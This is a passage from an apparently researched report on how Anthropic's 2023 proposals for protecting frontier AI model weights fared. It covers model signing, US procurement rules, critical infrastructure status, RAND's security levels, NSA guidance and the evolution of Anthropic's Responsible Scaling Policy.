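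The tool can sign models of any size and in any format. A developer can use its own keys or sign through Sigstore, which connects the signature to an identity such as an email account. The person checking the model enters the identity they expect, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. This guards against an impostor who signs a tampered model under another name. A developer that does not want to reveal when it signs unreleased models can use its own keys to stay out of Sigstore's public log.

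In June 2025, OpenSSF (2025) presented a specification for the signature format, with contributions from staff at Google, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Red Hat. The first release covered only models. Dataset signatures were planned, but without them the tool could not yet cover the first step in the chain of custody.

NVIDIA reports that it signs each model version in this format, which makes it the clearest public example of adoption. The other companies' work on the specification does not show that they sign their own models. The project called version 1.0 its first stable release, but Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), from that October, was still labeled "alpha", a term for early software.

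As of late 2026, there is little public evidence that signing has become routine among frontier developers. Signing may be more common than it looks, because public signatures mostly help people who download models. A company that keeps its weights private could sign every checkpoint and check every server without outsiders knowing, unless it told them.

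## Procurement rules and critical infrastructure status

A government can learn more about a company's security when it buys the company's products, because it can refuse to buy from suppliers that will not vouch for their practices. Anthropic's proposal to start with procurement contracts followed what the US government was already doing with ordinary software.

### From executive order to signed form

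On 12 May 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity*. Section 4 dealt with the software supply chain, which NIST said often lacked transparency and adequate controls against tampering. Executive orders direct federal agencies, not private companies, so this one could influence the software industry only through what those agencies bought.

NIST set out secure development practices in the SSDF. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and management, then told agencies in a September 2022 memorandum, M-22-18, to obtain a signed attestation from each of their software producers that it follows certain secure development practices. The White House approved a standard attestation form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology.

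Companies attested to their own practices, and nobody had to inspect them first. The form also covered only a subset of SSDF's practices, which Steve Lipner, the head of the software security industry group SAFECode, wrote was the group's main concern.

In its July 2023 post, Anthropic treated the policy as a proven success, writing that the software industry "has invested heavily" to meet SSDF's requirements and keep its federal contracts. It gave no figures, and the standard form was still eight months away, so companies were still preparing to comply. Their preparations suggest that the prospect of losing contracts can change what companies do, but not that the software became more secure.

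### Why Anthropic expected a market-wide effect

Many AI companies rent their computers from a few large cloud providers, which also sell to the government. If the government requires those providers to meet a stricter security standard, a provider may find it cheaper to run one system for everybody than two. Every AI company that rents from it then gets the better security, including those with no government contracts. Anthropic therefore expected procurement rules to have "an effect similar to broad market regulation", and to have it sooner than a law could.

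The argument works better for some controls than for others. A cloud provider can secure its buildings, restrict its own staff and offer all its customers a hardened build platform, but it does not decide which of an AI company's engineers may copy the weights. Only the AI company can impose two-party control on those engineers, so the government would need to require it in a contract with that company. The large providers also run separate data centres for government work, and could limit the most expensive controls to those.

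An AI company could avoid such terms by not selling to the government, so their influence depends on how much the government buys. According to *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, AI-related federal contracts grew by almost 150% in the year to August 2023. The total was still only $675 million across all suppliers.

### The repeal of January 2026

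On 23 January 2026, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) ended the attestation rules by rescinding M-22-18 and a companion memorandum. Russell Vought, the director of OMB, called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and complained that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware.

Each agency now writes its own policy to match its own risks. It may keep using the attestation form, and it may require suppliers to list the components in their software. SSDF is one of several documents that agencies "can reference". *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (Mayer Brown, 2026) describes the result as the end of the government-wide mandate. An agency could still write two-party control into a contract with an AI company, but Vought's memorandum does not mention AI or model weights.

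The repeal exposed a weakness in starting with procurement. OMB could impose the rules without a vote in Congress, and a later director could remove them just as easily. The Biden administration had tried to make them more durable by adding them to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standing rules for government purchasing. But *Software De-Simplified* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the Trump administration had already retracted that plan.

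Lipner argued that the form was not much of a burden, because any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet SSDF's requirements anyway. If so, the form changed little at those organisations and was mainly useful for pushing other suppliers to catch up.

The government also used its buying power against Anthropic in 2026, though not over security standards. The Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the company sued. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a March newspaper report that the US campaign in Iran was relying on Claude during this "bitter feud". A supplier in that position has reason to worry about what other conditions the government might put in a contract.

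### What critical infrastructure status brings

Anthropic's other request to government was about cooperation. A 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would debilitate the country's security, economy or public health. The government sorts them into 16 sectors.

The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for Congress, describes what a sector gets when it is designated critical infrastructure. One federal agency takes the lead in managing its risks. Coordinating councils let companies and officials discuss weaknesses in confidence. Most sectors also have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which collects and passes on warnings about threats. If one bank notices a new kind of attack, the financial sector's ISAC can warn other banks before the attackers reach them.

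The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates the system. According to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, the status brings help, often free, including security software, assistance after an attack, and real-time threat intelligence.

The package includes no binding security rules. The Congressional Research Service describes the partnerships as voluntary and says they depend on companies' willingness to pay for better security and to report incidents that may embarrass them. Banks must follow strict security rules, but these come from financial regulators with separate legal powers. An AI company with the same status would receive warnings about foreign hackers but would not be required to prevent a single engineer from copying its weights. According to Americans for Responsible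 Innovation, its main new duty would be to report cyber incidents under a 2022 law.

The legal definition also poorly fits Anthropic's main worry, the theft of model weights, because theft neither disables nor destroys the model, which keeps working for its customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists weight theft among the threats specific to AI, but much of its case for designation is that other sectors now depend on a handful of models, so one successful attack could spread through all those sectors. An agency that started from the legal definition might well give priority to keeping data centres running over protecting weights.

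### The sub-sector that nobody created

Anthropic suggested that AI could become "a special sub-sector of the existing IT sector". This was a modest proposal because the IT sector already had CISA as its lead agency, a council and an information-sharing centre. AI companies could have formed their own council within the sector, and officials would not have had to agree on a new lead agency. The Department of Homeland Security had set a precedent in January 2017, when it made election infrastructure a sub-sector without a new law.

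No AI sector or sub-sector followed. President Biden kept the existing 16 sectors when he renewed the framework in April 2024. His officials had considered adding space, but thought it was already too much a part of other sectors to be its own. They rejected the bioeconomy because its risks were not distinctive enough. The objection to space could also apply to AI, since nearly every sector uses AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that other agencies already oversaw the core of the space industry, whereas none has comparable authority over AI.

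*Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (American Security Project, 2026), published in June, found that data centres were not designated as critical infrastructure either, and that no federal agency was responsible for leading the response to an attack on them. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reported that in November AI industry groups were still lobbying for the designation.

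The government dismantled much of the system that Anthropic had wanted to join. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the arrangements under which companies and officials had consulted each other since 2006. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reports that many companies lost access to federal threat intelligence. CISA began running the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026.

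ANCHOR-CI may make a sub-sector less necessary. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told CyberScoop that it allows CISA's director to add individual companies to existing sectors, so CISA could add Anthropic to the IT sector by itself. The agency is also shifting its focus from broad sectors to the particular systems that attackers are most likely to target, as its acting director explained in GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*.

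Choosing a lead agency would still be difficult. Americans for Responsible Innovation favours CISA, which has experience with eight sectors. Hayden predicted a turf war because the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken larger roles in AI policy under President Trump. In the autumn, CISA was also missing from the government's newest AI security project, as Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

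### The nearest equivalents

Although AI companies never got the formal status, they and the government created several partial substitutes.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, came closest to a federal rule on weight security. VentureBeat quotes its requirement that developers of certain powerful models tell the government who possessed the weights and what "physical and cybersecurity measures" protected them. Because this requirement covered only reporting, a company with poor security could comply without improving it, as long as it described its measures accurately. Still, officials would have learned which companies had weaker security. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

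In August 2024, NIST signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. This access let officials examine what a model could do, which is separate from how well the company protected the model's files. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not cover all frontier developers or provide for publishing the results.

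Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the day after Anthropic's security post. In March 2025 the Forum said its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of their models. The agreement covered half of what Anthropic had proposed, the sharing between labs, but only for members and without the government as a party.

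President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 would have created an AI information-sharing centre under the Department of Homeland Security to circulate warnings about AI security among the existing critical sectors. A year later, Americans for Responsible Innovation said the AI sector still had no information-sharing mechanism of its own.

The main federal effort of 2026 began on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The order rules out using this scheme to create a licensing requirement.

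One of the order's stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft, but it does not specify how developers should protect their weights. It mentions insider risk only as a condition on the government's own access to the models.

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House announced on 14 July as Gold Eagle (S&P Global, 2026). AI developers and providers of essential services will use it to share information about weaknesses that AI has found, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). In this arrangement AI companies help banks and utilities defend themselves, whereas Anthropic had asked the government in 2023 to warn labs about people trying to steal from them. Labs may benefit too, since they run much of the same software.

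A presidential memorandum of 5 June comes closer to that request by directing the defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could include information sharing, joint testing and technical support.

All such sharing relies partly on a 2015 law that shields companies from some lawsuits over what they disclose. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), based on a Reuters report, that law was close to expiring in November 2026, when a US task force discussed standards for AI developers and ways to get more companies to report AI-powered attacks.

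### Binding duties to protect weights

By late 2026 a few governments had gone beyond voluntary arrangements, though without adopting Anthropic's first recommendation:

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Weight security | Two-party control required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish and follow their own plan for protecting unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders | No |
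| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, in effect from January 2027 | Close to California's after amendments | No |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | The Act requires adequate security for the most capable models; the voluntary code adds detail, such as encryption and limits on access | No |

California's law requires developers to follow their own published plans, so two-party control is mandatory only for those that include it. The European code is more demanding because signatories must state which attackers, including insiders, their security should withstand. Signatories may substitute other measures that achieve the same result.

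The state laws may not last in their present form. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Six months later the newsletter Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described three proposals that would instead leave stronger state laws in place, and would each create a federal regulator for frontier AI. None has passed, so they do not yet require anyone to protect model weights.

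### Costs, competition and state access

Security rules cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. Anthropic argued that even young labs could manage two-party control. California instead applied its rules on weight protection only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This spares start-ups, but it can leave out weights that need protection, because a small company's model may be as dangerous if stolen as a large company's.

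A related worry is that the rules would protect the leading companies from competition. Requirements that run through the big cloud providers could make AI developers more dependent on them, and two of those providers, Google and Amazon, are investors in Anthropic. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton quoted by VentureBeat argued that models with freely available weights counter market concentration, and that the evidence of extra risk from them was "quite limited". Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, agreed that the open models of the time were not the biggest risk, and took this as a reason for governments to regulate frontier models first. His reply addresses open models, but not the difficulty for new companies that want to compete at the frontier.

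The third objection is that cooperation gives the state too much power over private labs. Executive Order 14409 is formally voluntary, but it has been less clearly so in practice. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Later that month, Hess (2026) questioned in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* whether the review was voluntary.

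Early access may let officials find a dangerous capability, and let hospitals or power companies fix their systems, before criminals get the model. But the government then holds sensitive details about several companies' models in one place, which the Congressional Research Service warns could attract attackers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and judges who meets it, and that there are no public criteria for choosing the partners who get early access. It proposes outside assessors from federally funded research centres and published criteria from NIST.

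Boguslaw's unnamed sources expect critical infrastructure status to serve largely to increase surveillance of AI's critics, by making it easier for companies and law enforcement to share information about them. The benefits that Americans for Responsible Innovation lists concern attacks and supply chains, not protesters, and the status does not by itself create new surveillance powers. But the Department of Homeland Security has exempted ANCHOR-CI from the law that opens federal advisory committees to the public, so outsiders would find it hard to check what companies and officials told each other.

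## How the proposals were received

Anthropic's post attracted little comment when it came out. McKay's article in Maginative was a friendly two-minute summary that quoted nobody outside the company. He wrote that Anthropic was "leading by example" in adopting the practices it recommended, but his only evidence was Anthropic's own statement.

Someone also shared Anthropic's text on an online forum, where it got a short discussion. One reader was happy that the company was taking security seriously but "a little sad about the paucity of details" on public-private cooperation, the part they had thought about most. The complaint was fair, since Anthropic's section on cooperation is only three sentences long and leaves out which agency should lead and what labs should share.

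A later RAND report on governing AI security describes four possible arrangements: enforced standards for high-risk developers, government authorisation of developers for federal use, an industry consortium that certifies companies, and self-regulation with more sharing of intelligence and expertise. Authorisation for federal use resembles Anthropic's procurement proposal, and self-regulation with shared intelligence is close to what Anthropic wanted from critical infrastructure status.

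Another comment in the thread collected security advice from elsewhere, much of which Anthropic had left out. The list included background checks on key staff, outside audits, and keeping the most dangerous models on computers cut off from other networks. It also mentioned that someone with only a customer's account could send a model many questions and train an imitation on the answers. Two-party control cannot prevent this kind of theft because the thief never accesses the weights.

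### The British request and the scoring of the replies

In September 2023, the UK's Technology Secretary asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting the UK hosted on 1 and 2 November. The companies published their answers on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. One of the nine areas the request covered was security, including the security of model weights.

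*Security controls including securing model weights*, Anthropic's answer to the government on that subject, is only a few sentences long. The company called itself "a consistent advocate" for better security at AI labs, repeated part of the July post almost word for word, and referred the government to it for details of its views and practices. Since the post was vague about Anthropic's own progress, officials could not have learned from the answer which controls were already in place.

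On the same day, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what a good policy might contain. It lists eight groups of security practices. It recommends reducing the risk from insiders by screening staff according to their roles, making the board responsible for security, and watching for signs of trouble throughout their employment. It also advises companies to track and authenticate their models and data, which overlaps with Anthropic's chain of custody. The security section does not mention two-party control, and the government stressed that it was not mandating any particular combination of policies.

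Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues then compared six companies' answers with the guide's 42 practices, in a rapid review published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Their group of 15 researchers gave two points if a company met a practice, one if it might, and none if it failed to. At least two people assigned and checked each score. The maximum was 84 points, which they converted to percentages:

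| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Controls on training data; it answered only about users' data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | No published policy on safeguards for more capable models |
| Microsoft | 75% | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished policy for such safeguards |
| OpenAI | 74% | Had not yet published that policy |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting on models and sharing information |
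| Meta | 48% | Weight security and preventing misuse |

The scores measure how well the companies' written policies matched the guide, not how secure the companies were. They also provide little evidence about the July post, because Anthropic did particularly well in a different area. It was the only company that had already published a policy for scaling up its safeguards, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

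Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues did bring up Anthropic's first recommendation, multi-party authorization, in their comments on Microsoft. They called the company's security controls excellent but thought it could show more commitment to protecting weights through measures such as this one. The government's security section did not name the measure, so the reviewers must have known it from elsewhere, possibly from Anthropic's post or from ordinary security practice, which at least one of them knew professionally.

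The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, made a different kind of criticism. Its *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) describes most of the government's requests as fine, but adds that company policies do not address some key priorities at all.

### Clinton and the advocates of open models

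Meta publishes the weights of many of its models, which made a low score on keeping weights secret almost unavoidable. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledged that this touched on an "emotive debate" about whether developers should publish frontier models.

VentureBeat presented both sides of that debate in an article in late 2023. Jason Clinton, who had joined Anthropic from Google nine months earlier to run its security, said he probably spent "almost half" of his time thinking about how to protect the one file that held Claude's weights. He said the company's greater concern was proliferation, meaning the spread of a powerful technology to criminals, terrorists or hostile states. He knew that some people assumed it was protecting the weights as valuable intellectual property.

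Clinton's estimate shows his priorities, but not how well he protected the file. Anthropic then had roughly 300 employees, and VentureBeat described his team, which also handled physical security, as small. At SL3, RAND would expect a company that size to have at least two dozen people on its security team.

Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, told VentureBeat that "security usually comes from being open". A company that relies on obscurity is safe only until someone works out what it is doing. The argument is strong when applied to ordinary software, because outsiders can examine an open system and find flaws that the developers missed.

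Patry's argument works better against secretive security teams than against guarding weights. A lock maker can publish a lock's design while its customers keep their keys private. Similarly, an AI company could let outsiders examine its approval system and still keep its weights private. RAND asks for something similar at SL3, where the company gives outside testers the design and code of its security systems.

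Heather Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out another difference between open-source software and open weights. A flaw in open-source software was usually most likely to hurt the people who had chosen to install it, whereas open weights are most likely to hurt the targets of whoever misuses them, such as victims of identity theft by deepfake.

William Falcon, the head of the software company Lightning AI, thought it was "too late" to worry about leaks. He said people knew how to train models and the open-source community was catching up very quickly. He also argued that open models let more researchers build defences against cyberattacks.

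Falcon's first point is relevant to how much a company achieves by guarding its weights. According to RAND, the right level of security for a model depends partly on whether similar abilities are already available some other way.

If open models catch up within a few months, someone who steals a closed model gets its abilities only a few months before they could download something similar. Those months can still matter. If a new model is good at finding flaws in software, for example, hospitals and banks need time to fix their systems before criminals have an equally good one. A thief could also take unreleased models, which may be further ahead. But as long as open models keep catching up, protecting weights will mostly delay the spread of dangerous abilities, and the delay helps only if people use it to prepare.

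The Stanford and Princeton researchers argued more carefully that policymakers should ask how much risk open weights add compared with closed models or existing technology. If someone can get the same help from a textbook or a closed model, publishing the weights does little extra harm. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology recommended their work to policymakers "who discuss AI weights like munitions rather than a medium".

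Their finding that evidence of added risk was limited applied to the models of 2023. Clinton agreed that those models were not the main concern, as did Sella Nevo, a co-author of RAND's report on weights. Nevo thought it "eminently plausible" that models would matter greatly for national security within two years, for instance because they could help someone develop biological weapons. The US government agency NTIA summarises a similar case for restricting weights, that limits on models trained on biological data might keep some people from designing or making something dangerous. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether to act on a forecast before there was evidence for it.

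Much of this criticism concerned a ban on publishing weights, which Anthropic's post did not propose. A developer can favour open models and still protect the ones it has not released. Meta, for example, published Llama 2 but also promised that only employees who needed access to its unreleased frontier weights would have it.

### What RAND's experts recommended

The most thorough independent advice on protecting model weights came from a RAND report, for which researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. An interim version listed about 40 ways to steal weights. The final version, published in 2024, lists 38, in nine groups that range from cracking passwords to a military takeover of the building. Most of these methods have been used in real attacks on other kinds of systems.

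Two-party control helps against some of these methods, such as bribing an employee or stealing a password, but does little against a compromised supplier or equipment that picks up signals leaking from a computer. RAND warns that strong defences against one group of attacks do not make up for weak defences against another.

The interviews support Anthropic's concern about insiders. The experts estimated that, at an average technology company with basic security, bribery had a 60 to 80% chance of bringing the most capable criminal groups closer to the weights, and a chance above 80% for the most capable states. These figures are rough averages of their opinions, since many such attacks never become public.

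RAND used these estimates to decide which protections belonged at each of its five security levels, which Anthropic later drew on in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Each level includes everything in the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of the attack | Relevant measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | None of Anthropic's proposals |
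| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SSDF |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Two people approve changes to sensitive code; no permanent access |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading states | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | SLSA Level 3 for all software |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Nobody works with the system alone |

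The sizes describe outside attackers. An insider has far less money and help but starts with access. RAND groups insiders with some outside attackers at SL3 because stopping either takes a similar investment. Critics later objected that Anthropic's policy excluded some insiders from the threats it covered.

RAND's security levels make Anthropic's proposals look less demanding than the post suggested. Anthropic called SSDF and SLSA the "gold standard" of secure development, but RAND expects a company to follow SSDF at SL2, a level that isn't designed to stop insiders. RAND asks for SLSA only at SL4 and describes it as useful but "far from a guarantee".

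Anthropic also wrote that large technology companies already used two-party control against "the most advanced threat actors". RAND's recommendations suggest that two-party control is necessary against such attackers but far from enough. At SL4, guards and digital systems must prevent even two people together from physically reaching the protected computers without further approval. In 2024, RAND thought no company could yet reach SL5, and that the technology needed might take about five years to develop and install.

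RAND's version of two-party control covers less than Anthropic's. It requires a second person for changes to sensitive code, and approval from several people, including a senior executive, for each full copy of the weights. Anthropic wanted two-party control on every system that companies use to develop or run frontier models.

RAND also named eight urgent priorities for AI companies, and multi-party authorization is not one of them. They include reducing the number of people with access to the weights, keeping all copies on a few monitored systems, and setting up programmes to detect insider threats. RAND does not explain the omission, but it chose measures that companies had not yet fully adopted, so it may have left out two-party control because some already had it.

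Some of the experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about capping how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a measure Anthropic later adopted. Supporters thought a cap would prevent theft without much inconvenience, while opponents expected it to hinder legitimate work and fail to stop thieves.

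### The NSA's guidance and the question of influence

In April 2024 the NSA published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with CISA, the FBI, and cybersecurity agencies from the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This guidance comes closer than the British guide to Anthropic's first recommendation. It advises organisations to let only a set of privileged users access model weights, under "two-person control" and "two-person integrity". It also recommends digital signatures to confirm where each part of an AI system came from.

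The guidance is for organisations that run AI systems developed by others, not for frontier labs. The NSA (2024) named defence contractors and the owners of national security systems as its main audience. Some of them may run open models, whose weights anyone can download, so two-person control cannot keep those weights secret. It can still make it harder for one employee to tamper with the organisation's copy, or to steal a version further trained on the organisation's confidential data.

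By August 2024, AI companies also broadly agreed on the need to protect weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that every developer's policy it studied included a commitment to secure weights against more sophisticated thieves as models became more dangerous. Four days before Anthropic's post, several of those companies had promised the White House that they would protect unreleased weights, so the post cannot have prompted that promise. Anthropic may have influenced it privately, since the company said it had advocated for the White House commitments.

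One possible link between Anthropic and RAND is Clinton, whom RAND thanks as one of the experts it consulted. But when RAND discusses companies' own policies, it cites the Responsible Scaling Policy rather than the July post. It also recommends a chapter of the 2020 book by Google's engineers, which described approval by a second person three years before Anthropic's post. Clinton had spent 11 years at Google, so Anthropic and RAND may both have been drawing on what large technology companies already did.

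RAND's influence on the NSA is easier to see. The NSA writes in the conclusion of its guidance that weights "uniquely represent the result of many costly and challenging prerequisites" for training advanced models. RAND's interim report had used almost the same words, which VentureBeat quoted months before the guidance came out. The NSA already knew about two-person control before Anthropic proposed it, and had been trying to impose the rule on its own administrators since 2013.

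## From the 2023 policy to the controls activated in May 2025

Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023, eight weeks after the security post. The policy included the practices that the post had recommended, but only for models more dangerous than any the company had yet built. Anthropic activated that level of protection 20 months later, in May 2025.

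### How safeguards rise with capability

Under the RSP, the protection a model needs depends on what it can do. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the older versions defined capability levels and the safety and security measures that would keep risk acceptable at each. Anthropic (2023) called them AI Safety Levels (ASLs), after the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

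| Level in version 1.0 | Models it covered | Protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, including Claude 2 | Should stop opportunistic attackers |
| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or some ability to act autonomously | Non-state attackers unlikely to succeed; states only at significant expense |
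| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm caused directly by a model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months, and also each time "effective compute" grew fourfold. This measure combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. The tests were meant to give a warning while effective compute could still grow about sixfold before the model became dangerous. A model that narrowly passed one test could therefore have its effective compute grow fourfold before the next test without becoming dangerous.

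If testing produced a warning sign, Anthropic had to pause training unless ASL-3 security was in place. If a model had already passed the ASL-3 threshold, the company would lock down the weights, and its chief executive and head of security would meet to consider deleting them.

Anthropic disregarded the model's safety training in its tests. It counted any ability that somebody could bring out for less than 1% of the cost of training the model, because a thief could remove the safeguards for about that much. A model's level therefore depended on what it could do if stolen rather than on how it behaved for customers.

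This arrangement gave managers a commercial reason to pay for security. If the company fell behind on protecting weights, it would have to stop training better models.

### What version 1.0 took from the post

The ASL-3 commitments are in an appendix to version 1.0, on a page that links to "Frontier Model Security". Anthropic wrote that it must follow "specifications like SSDF and SLSA" to make its infrastructure tamper-proof, with a secure build pipeline and digital signature checks at deployment, and that its programmes against insider threats should "require multi-party controls".

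The ASL-2 commitments, which covered the models Anthropic had at the time, included none of this. They repeated Anthropic's White House promises on protecting weights and added general measures such as staff training and visitor logs. Anthropic did not commit in September to using two-party control for Claude 2, although in July it had urged every developer of frontier models to adopt the practice.

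The company reasoned that merely possessing a model like Claude 2 did not pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It also said it had already started on the ASL-3 measures and thought the ASL-3 commitments might start to constrain it within a year or two. But if its models had stopped improving, Anthropic could have left out two-party control indefinitely without breaking its policy.

The new wording was also vaguer. In the post, Anthropic had asked for two-party control on all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models, but the policy did not name any systems. A company could have applied "multi-party controls" to a single storage system and claimed to comply. Anthropic described the items in the appendix as "security themes" and a high-level summary.

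In other ways, version 1.0 went further than the post, partly because Anthropic had consulted the researchers who were writing RAND's report on model weights. At ASL-3, employees would work with the weights through managed tools instead of downloading them. Anthropic would limit the number of queries per set of credentials, which makes it harder to train an imitation on a model's answers. It would also share training techniques and settings only with staff who needed them, a restriction that neither of the post's two practices required.

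### The fuller lists that Anthropic promised

Anthropic promised to publish more comprehensive lists of its ASL-2 and ASL-3 security measures once RAND's report was out. RAND published the report in May 2024, but Anthropic's revised policy that October included neither list.

The revised policy repeated the old ASL-2 summary almost word for word. Anthropic left out one measure, monitoring for customers who try to copy a model through its answers, because it did not consider its current models dangerous enough to need it. Anthropic later referred readers to a separate company website for more about its ASL-2 controls.

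For ASL-3, Anthropic published three partial substitutes: an October 2024 plan, a May 2025 report on selected measures, and a February 2026 Risk Report with a section on "notable security controls". The plan, with 17 groups of measures, came closest to the promised length, but it described what Anthropic intended to do, while Anthropic had promised a list of what it had done.

Anthropic had a reason to withhold some details, since a complete description of its defences would help attackers. But an attacker gains little from learning that a company requires two people to approve access, and much more from learning which employees can approve it or which systems are exempt. Anthropic could have published a list of controls, with the systems each one covered in general terms, without identifying the approvers or the exemptions.

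### Still building two-party control in May 2024

In July 2023 Anthropic said it was "implementing" two-party control. The work was still going on ten months later, when its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described multi-party authorization with time limits as one of the security team's main areas of focus. The company thought its greatest risk came from attackers taking over an employee's device, which helps explain the priority.

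Anthropic reported that ASL-3 security would change "every aspect of employees' day-to-day workflows". It said staff had received the new approval rule well because they already reviewed each other's work in engineering, research, communications and finance. This is the company's own account, but it fits the original post's argument that two-party control suits young labs, since a company that has always reviewed code has less to change than one used to letting engineers work alone.

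About 8% of Anthropic's employees were working on security or related areas by then, and the company expected that share to grow.

In the same document, Anthropic began to argue against fixing the details of its controls in advance. It proposed instead to state a goal, such as stopping non-state attackers, and to show that it had met the goal before relying on the protections. It suggested showing this with detailed lists of controls, a review by disinterested experts, and approval by the board.

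### What changed in version 2.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0 of the policy, took effect on 15 October 2024. In it, Anthropic replaced the old list of ASL-3 measures with a goal: to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". To show that it had met this goal, the company would have to satisfy four criteria:

- identify the likely attackers and their methods, and plan how to update that analysis;
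- follow established security frameworks, covering access, the software supply chain, monitoring and staffing;
- make plans to audit the security programme and report the findings to management;
- document how models would meet the standard on other companies' computers.

The policy still mentioned SSDF, but only as one of several documents to follow "where appropriate". It no longer mentioned SLSA or multi-party controls by name. It did call for Anthropic to check the integrity of its software and minimise access to the weights. Anthropic could use SLSA and two-party control for those purposes, but it could also choose other methods.

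Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 standard. It dropped the requirement to restrict knowledge of training techniques and concentrated on protecting the weights. Version 1.0 had aimed to make theft expensive even for states, but the new standard covered only broad, untargeted attacks by states and excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would not make a state much more dangerous, and said it would confirm this by testing. It described the new scope as a clarification in its list of changes, though version 1.0 had partly covered the attackers now excluded.

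The named practices also appeared the same day in a separate plan on Anthropic's website, which gave what the company called "non-binding descriptions" of its future safeguards. Anthropic planned to use multi-party authorization and mandatory code review to end permanent, high-level access to model weights. To get temporary access, an employee would need a hardware security key, a justification and another employee's approval. The company would also build software using frameworks such as SLSA and require a provenance record for each software package.

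The plan was far more detailed than version 1.0. It included fake model weights to lure and expose intruders, research tools that gave no direct access to the real weights, and sweeps of the offices for hidden listening devices. Anthropic said many of the measures were already in place, but did not say which. But the plan had less formal status than the policy. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic did not say that changes to the plan needed anyone's approval.

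### The argument over flexibility

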